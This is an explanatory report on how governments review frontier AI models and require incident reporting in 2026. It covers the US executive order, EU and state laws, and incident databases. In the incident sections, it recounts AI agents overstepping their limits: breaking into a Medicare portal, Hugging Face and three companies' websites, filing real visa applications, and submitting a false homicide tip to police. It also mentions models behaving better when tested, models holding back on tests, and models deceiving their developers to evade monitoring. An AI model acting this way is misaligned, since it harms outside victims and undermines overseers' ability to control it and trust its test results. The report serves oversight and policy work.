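# What Evidence a Government Needs to Review AI Models: Incident Reports, Vulnerability Reports, Audit Trails and Independent Checks

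## What a government review of an AI model decides, and the evidence it draws on

A government review of an AI model is an official examination of the model, or of the company that built it, that informs a decision about the model's release, use or correction. An examination can count as a review even if the government cannot block anything. The models at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these models now run as agents, meaning they can use tools and take actions as well as produce text.

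The company under review holds most of the evidence. As the model's developer, it runs the first tests, keeps the logs, often hears of failures before anyone else, and writes the documents that officials read. Outsiders add some evidence when security researchers report flaws, victims complain, and a few independent laboratories run tests. The value of a review depends on how much of this evidence reaches the reviewer and whether the reviewer can check it.

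### How the American review works

The United States built its current process in the summer of 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. President Donald Trump postponed a first White House ceremony because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, and one section covers the review.

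A developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

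For a covered model, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offers three days still complies. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together during this stage.

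Under the order, the developer gives the government access to the model and nothing else. The text has provisions to protect the developer's secrets, but it doesn't list any documents to hand over, such as training records, logs, a history of past failures or internal test results. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned participating companies to expect probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points), but a company that declines to answer breaks no rule in the order. The order provides for access to covered models, yet the NSA has to decide whether a model is covered before that access begins. Either developers give the agency earlier access informally, or the agency relies on the developers' own numbers to make the decision.

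The Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA share the lead, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a consulting role. This is something of a demotion for NIST, which houses CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the government's testing and standards centre for advanced AI. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing test results. The new process gives a central role to the NSA, and intelligence agencies tend to publish little. In August the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

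Formally, the agencies decide whether a model is covered and, jointly with its developer, who may use it early. They do not decide whether it is released, and nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes how both the May draft and the final text ruled that out.

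The process has been less orderly in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced them out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the source of this chronology, describes these steps together as an informal licensing regime. CNBC also reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to dictate which companies get early access. The story relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government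 does not approve releases.

The Center is a progressive advocacy group critical of this administration, but its central fact is solid, because OpenAI itself said it had held back a model at officials' request. The word "licensing" is harder to defend, because export controls are a separate power that the June order neither created nor removed, and a licence normally comes with a published standard that an applicant can meet. A developer in 2026 instead faces a voluntary review whose staff cannot refuse a release, run by a government that has shown it can take a model off the market by other means. Evidence from the review could inform a decision to withdraw a model, and the company would have no published rule to cite in contesting it.

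### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to work out the details in a framework. They finished on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed as much to CBS News and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen the document either, or when companies would start to use it, as Constantin (2026) found in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the two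 are one voice.)

The last of those unknowns matters outside the United States, since British testers depend on American companies for access. The order has so little detail that it leaves many more questions open than Conner lists. Nobody outside the process can tell what documents a developer must supply, how long the agencies test, whether they look at anything besides hacking ability, what happens after a bad result, or whether they check the released model against the one they tested. The Congressional Research Service had already noted that a voluntary scheme can leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Without the framework, nobody can judge how far any of these has happened.

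There are good reasons to keep part of it secret. A published hacking benchmark would soon leak into training data, and attackers could learn from it what the government worries about. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not obviously the list of documents a developer has to produce. The secrecy also affects developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models, which anyone may download, were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right has asked for publication.

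### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

Anyone looking for federal evidence on AI models now has to search under two names. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a further order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the instruction does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose new statutory wording.

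The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI for the federal term "super intelligence". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter. In the technical literature, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Readers therefore can't infer how capable a system is from an agency's statement that it has reviewed a "super intelligence" system.

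Agencies have followed the instruction unevenly. NIST edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, while the State and Energy Departments have used both terms on the same page, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Trump also used the new term for a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, and in October chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force began work within two weeks and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

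### Britain, the European Union and California

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is almost purely a testing body. It belongs to the government's technology department, employs its own researchers, tests models before and after release with the developers' consent, and publishes some of what it finds. It is not a regulator and cannot compel access, order a fix or impose a fine. Its findings have an effect only if developers or ministers act on them.

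The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which is binding law. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines and, in extreme cases, by restricting a model or removing it from the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but they may have to answer its questions afterwards.

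California relies mainly on company documents. Under a state law in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about the most serious incidents. The attorney general can sue over violations. State officials can therefore judge whether a company made the required disclosures and followed its own plan, but this does not establish whether the model is safe.

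### Four questions

Whatever its legal form, a review has to answer four questions, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for the next.

To decide what a model can do, a reviewer relies mainly on capability tests. The developer runs some of these and summarises them in a system card (a published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks), and outsiders run others. Reports of vulnerabilities that the model has found in live software also count as evidence. A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools and too few attempts, or it may have held back. To judge a reported failure, the reviewer needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

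The danger a model poses depends on its behaviour as well as its ability, since a model that can delete a company's files may never do so unless told to. The second question is therefore how the model behaves, especially what it does without being asked. Tests can examine this, but a model may recognise a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave better during it. Logs of ordinary use avoid some of this distortion, as do reports of incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it) and near misses (events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one). An incident report shows that a behaviour can occur, but to judge how common it is, the reviewer also needs to know how much the model was used.

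Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account checks and sealed test environments meant to keep a model's abilities from causing harm. Someone has to attack them to find out whether they work. Hired testers do this, and so do users and researchers who report model flaws, which are repeatable ways in which a model behaves unsafely or its safeguards fail. Testers can measure raw ability better on a copy with the safeguards removed, but they can't use that copy to test the safeguards. A review of both abilities and safeguards therefore needs both versions, and "access to the model" in the American order could mean either.

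The remaining question is whether the developer can detect and correct failures. The best evidence is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what a system and its operators did. A reviewer can use it to reconstruct when a failure began, when staff noticed it, whether their own monitoring or an outsider's complaint alerted them, and how long the fix took. External audits also provide evidence. A record with no failures is almost useless as evidence on its own, because a company without working monitors would also report none.

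The published American review covers part of the first of these four questions. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, which are only one kind of dangerous capability a model might have. It doesn't cover how a model behaves, how well its safeguards hold up or how well its developer would notice problems. The secret framework may go further.

### Five tests of evidence

Officials can use five tests to decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. The tests apply to all the kinds described above.

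Evidence is complete if it covers everything in its stated scope, including the bad results. To apply this test, a reviewer has to know the total from which the evidence came. For example, ten incident reports may cover most of the incidents at a developer that monitors all its agents, but only a small share at a developer that monitors one agent in twenty.

A record has integrity if it hasn't been changed since it was first written and someone other than its keeper can confirm that. Honest companies often fail this test by overwriting old logs or revising an account after lawyers have read it.

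Evidence is independent when the developer under review does not control its content, selection or publication. A developer may control some of these but not others. For example, an outside laboratory may write up its findings freely but have tested only what the developer let it test, or it may need the developer's permission to publish.

A result is reproducible if another competent team with the same model and materials would get the same result. Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so the team should try to reproduce a rate over many runs. A small sample leaves that rate very uncertain. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to about 65 percent. A report that gives only the 30 percent success rate, without the number of attempts, leaves readers unable to judge this uncertainty.

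Evidence is timely if it arrives before the government decides and still describes the model under review. Developers update models after release, and change the safeguards around them even more often, so a sound test from March may no longer describe the product in June.

Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. An incident report filed within a day will be incomplete, but holding it until the full investigation is finished may make it too late to prevent a repeat. The American benchmark should do well on independence if government staff run it themselves, but outside laboratories can't reproduce its scores while it stays classified.

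## When an AI incident has to be reported, and to whom

Before an incident at an AI company can become evidence for a reviewer, someone at the company has to notice it, decide that it is serious enough to report, and tell an authority that can use the information. Officials then have to read the report and follow it up. The process can fail at any of these steps, but most legal deadlines limit only how long a developer may take to report an incident after discovering it.

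### Twelve weeks from a break-in to an email

In the best-documented case of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June (18 June in California, the date the Australian prime minister has used). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had given it the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then took public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

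OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare portal intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The team did the review because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that attack, the Medicare intrusion might well have gone unnoticed.

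The company then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It says it wanted to finish its investigation first and give agencies a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. The email accurately described a "security vulnerability", but this put the news that an AI agent had broken into a government server in the same queue as ordinary bug reports. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-defence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

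The intrusion went undetected for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to report it, and the report spent nine more days inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have shortened only OpenAI's 29-day delay. Better monitoring would have led to earlier detection, and a designated place to send such reports would have reduced the delay inside the government.

### Three other events of 2026

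Anthropic was testing its model Claude on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself and published it on 9 October. One application dates from May and the other nineteen from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Catching the May application could have prevented the others.

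The same disclosure covered a false tip to the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police tip form to write that it recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and no detective saw it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so the company did not know about the tip for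 most of the delay that the police called "unacceptable".

Google learned through a contractor that its Gemini model had broken into other companies' websites. In May, the contractor, Irregular, was testing the model's hacking skills. Gemini reached the internet, found public information there and guessed its way into three websites that it took to be part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) reports that the incident became public on 18 September only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

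### What American states count as an incident

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report events like these, so the binding American rules come from three states. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to a "critical safety incident", which they define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event qualifies if it falls into one of four categories:

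- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws set the level of catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
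- A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires several conditions to be met together. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the Hugging Face attack. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but it was not clear that they had hidden anything from OpenAI. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. A material increase in catastrophic risk looked hardest to show, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. California officials concluded that the attack fell below the threshold.

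Arnold and Llerena object most to the order of events that this test assumes. The laws make the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to a greater danger, but often only an investigation can establish this. The laws also require little more than a date and a short summary from a developer that does report.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
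| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | A law-enforcement or public-safety agency suited to the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours | The state |
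| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As under Article 55 |
| EU code of practice: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As under Article 55 |
| EU code of practice: a death | 10 days | As under Article 55 |
| EU code of practice: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As under Article 55 |

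The Californian deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly can, in practice, report an incident later than one that monitors them well. Time that passes before a contractor tells the developer about an incident doesn't count either, because the duty to report falls on the developer. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois, 72 hours instead of 15 days, will speed up reports of a narrow class of disasters, most of which the authorities would hear about from the news anyway.

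### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible measures to correct them. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

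The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American list, since it includes indirect harm and one seriously ill person is enough. But it still requires harm, and it is unclear whether a break-in that damages nothing counts. The European Commission has issued guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding, and they doubt that the Act's own definition covers the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has also drafted more detailed guidance on serious incidents, but that draft covers a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious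 AI incidents* advises developers that they may use the draft as a reference point, although it does not address Article 55.

The code of practice fills some of these gaps. It is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by following it or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its ninth commitment covers serious incidents. Developers who follow the code report by the deadlines in the table, which run from the time they learn that their model was involved. They also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer can therefore file an incomplete report early and add the missing information later.

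It is also unclear how the rules apply to models still under test. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Nobody has settled what happens when a model leaves a closed test and attacks real systems. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating in September whether to amend the law. The question matters because the most capable models spend months inside their developers' systems before release, sometimes with their safeguards off.

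In practice, developers have been deciding for themselves what to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI filed no formal report about a later-discovered incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby code, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew of the incident anyway and was in contact with the company. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The practical advantage of the European system over one that only receives reports is that the regulator can demand information about any event it hears of, even when a vague definition leaves unclear whether the developer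 had to report it.

### The federal definitions, which bind nobody

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, takes a different approach. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It introduces the term "SI control incident" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI) for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. An event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

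An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in a webpage and the agent obeys them, the agencies regard the action as instructed and look elsewhere for the main cause. They also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information, while a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. An agent that hacks a stranger's server causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission may cause only a control incident.

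A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A clear example would be if Claude had filled in the real visa form and the site had crashed before Claude could press the button.

Many researchers define "near miss" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a working definition based on effects, in which a near miss is an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The visa applications were at most a near miss by this definition, because the State Department processed none of them, but they look like a full incident by the agencies' definition, because Claude left its practice environment. A law that required "near-miss reporting" without specifying which definition applies would let developers choose.

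The document sets out ten practices in five stages, and the last stage covers reporting. It asks developers to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). Hoefer describes channels for developers to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about both incidents and near misses. The agencies also want companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance, and to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing these test environments, but all ten practices are voluntary, so it does not require developers to notify anyone.

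The White House is planning its own reporting channel. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must report such incidents at once and quickly repair any damage. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the Force asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The planned channel is broader than the agencies' guidance because it also covers jailbreaks, in which a person uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The Force's demand is hard to enforce without a statute, but developers may comply anyway because the White House has already used export controls to take models off the market. It is not yet clear whether a developer that has reported an incident to the three agencies will also have to report it to Michael.

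### The four events under each definition

Applied to the published facts, the definitions give the results below.

| Event | Occurred | Developer learned | Notice to others | State "critical safety incident" | EU "serious incident" | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's visa applications | One in May, nineteen in August | Date unclear | US government, date unclear; public 9 October | No | Unlikely, none of the listed harms | Yes |
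| Claude's false tip | 18 July | Late September | Police early October; public 9 October | No | Unlikely, none of the listed harms | Probably |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Services Australia 10 September | Very doubtful | Doubtful, depends on non-binding guidance and the testing exemption | Yes |
| Gemini's three intrusions | May | End of July | Public 18 September | Very doubtful | Doubtful, for the same reasons | Probably |

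The state laws require incidents to be reported, but they probably cover none of the four. Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that no agent break-out so far has clearly met the reporting threshold. The federal definition probably covers all four but doesn't require anyone to report them.

The false tip comes closest to what an ordinary reader would call deception, since the model posed as a witness. It falls outside the state laws because the model deceived the police, not Anthropic. It is also the hardest case for the federal definition. The better reading is that "implicit" policies include not giving false evidence to the police. But a company that preferred not to report could argue that the model did as its operator asked, since Anthropic had told it to make up tasks and perform them on random pages, and had not forbidden it to submit forms.

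The Gemini case is similarly difficult because the testers had asked it to hack and it believed the three sites were permitted targets. But the federal definition doesn't depend on what an agent believes, and the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as one way a control incident can arise. It is less clear who should report. The guidance covers organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them, so it applies to both Irregular and Google, while the state duty applies only to the developer.

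### GovAI's seven recommendations

The think tank GovAI examined these gaps in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, before Anthropic's disclosures and the federal guidance. It observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the American states and the EU:

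1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. All four events in the table happened before or outside ordinary customer use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU rules do not require one, even after a report.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that the victim of an intrusion can find out whose agent was responsible. Services Australia learned this only because OpenAI told it.
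5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they carry out the plan, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The last recommendation has a voluntary precedent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities with one another, but it found the details of how the companies use the agreement unclear. They share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

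Arnold and Llerena would approach the first two recommendations differently. They would ask what information would most change a government's understanding of the risks, rather than search for a perfect definition of losing control. A report would be due when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. The Medicare and Gemini intrusions would easily qualify. Because this approach would give regulators a good deal of discretion, Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to refine the rules over time. They add that reports are of little use if they stay with a state agency that has little authority, and that some state laws restrict sharing what companies submit about their internal use of models.

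### Near misses and the fear of too many reports

The visa applications show why near misses should be reported. One stray application in May harmed nobody, but it revealed the weakness that produced nineteen more. Hoefer writes that an accident reveals one failure, while a collection of near misses can reveal what repeatedly almost fails and which safeguards catch it.

If near misses are much more common than escapes from test environments, a state emergency office could receive more reports than it can read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of agents escaped over the summer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compares the problem to that of a company's cybersecurity team deciding what counts as an attack. If the definition is too narrow,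 the team misses attacks, and if it is too wide, the team wastes time. If it is too complicated, attackers get more time while the team works out whether an event qualifies.

One option is to vary reporting requirements by severity. Apollo Research proposes 24-hour notice only for incidents that threaten national security. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report most events periodically, in aggregate, and reserve rapid reports for the few that need an urgent response. This seems right for near misses, where a reviewer would learn more from a monthly count by type than from a thousand separate forms. But it requires an agreed severity scale, and until one exists, developers decide which of their own failures are minor. The three federal agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

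The industry has warned about deadlines as well as the volume of reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May, urges governments to define incidents precisely and to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, but its concern is reasonable, because a wrong first report can do harm and staff who are writing to a regulator are not containing the incident. Requiring a short initial notice and a full report later would address most of this concern, and the EU code already works that way. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited in order to be thorough, which left the hole in a government server open for four more weeks.

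### Whether a report should protect the company that files it

A candid report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. American companies have no constitutional privilege against incriminating themselves (their employees do), so a legislature can compel them to report, though compelling candour is harder. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court may write as little as the law allows, send every draft through its lawyers, or look less hard for incidents. The last would do the most damage, because the reporting deadlines start only when the company discovers an incident.

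The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this to the EU's treatment of data breaches, where a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report anonymously and in aggregate. That works for counts of minor events but offers little protection when an event is distinctive, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the details would identify the company.

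A safe harbour goes further by changing the legal consequences. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would legally shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also includes a version for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

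The objection to a safe harbour is that if reporting an incident removes liability, people whose servers an agent has broken into lose their claim, and the developer has less reason to contain its agents. There may not be much liability to remove, partly because the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that when an agent acts by itself, no clearly responsible party can be identified. But a civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent, and a broad safe harbour enacted now would also remove any specific liability that legislatures later create for what agents do.

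A better reply is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A victim could still sue, using evidence from its own systems or documents obtained by court order, but could not use the report as a confession. American aviation gives even stronger protection. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

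A similar rule for AI would have covered the single visa application in May if Anthropic had found it and reported it promptly. It would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because that had a victim and OpenAI took 29 days to report it. Such a rule would encourage developers to find small failures early and report them fast. But a pilot usually knows about the mistake, while a developer may have to search billions of runs to find one. The developer would still have to pay for that search, even if a safe harbour made it more willing to report what it found.

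## What incident totals show and what they hide

Incident totals are hard to interpret because the number of reports depends not only on how often AI systems fail, but also on how much people use them, how closely anyone watches, and who is willing to publish. Officials who receive reports will still want to count them, and so will developers whose systems have few.

### How the public collections work

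Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018, and a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs to one already on the list. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Risks that have not yet harmed anyone go on a separate list of "issues". The paper also introduced the "variant", a repeat of a known incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

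*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) states that the AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. Incident numbers had reached about 1,470 by then, which works out to roughly four reports per incident. By mid-November, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. That is a serial number, so it gives only an approximate total.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. Its monitor draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify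 the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label. For each new event, the software finds the ten most similar events on file, and a language model decides whether to merge any of them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the daily total as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not verify the news it collects, and says the monitor probably captures only some events.

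The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone, but its scope is wider and includes misleading marketing and environmental damage. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it adds no new events.

No government publishes a comparable register for general-purpose AI. The EU and California receive reports of serious incidents but have no duty to publish them individually, and their legal thresholds exclude most events. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define the terms and open a path to federal reporting. McGregor concedes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not shared their own incident data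 in the way he had hoped.

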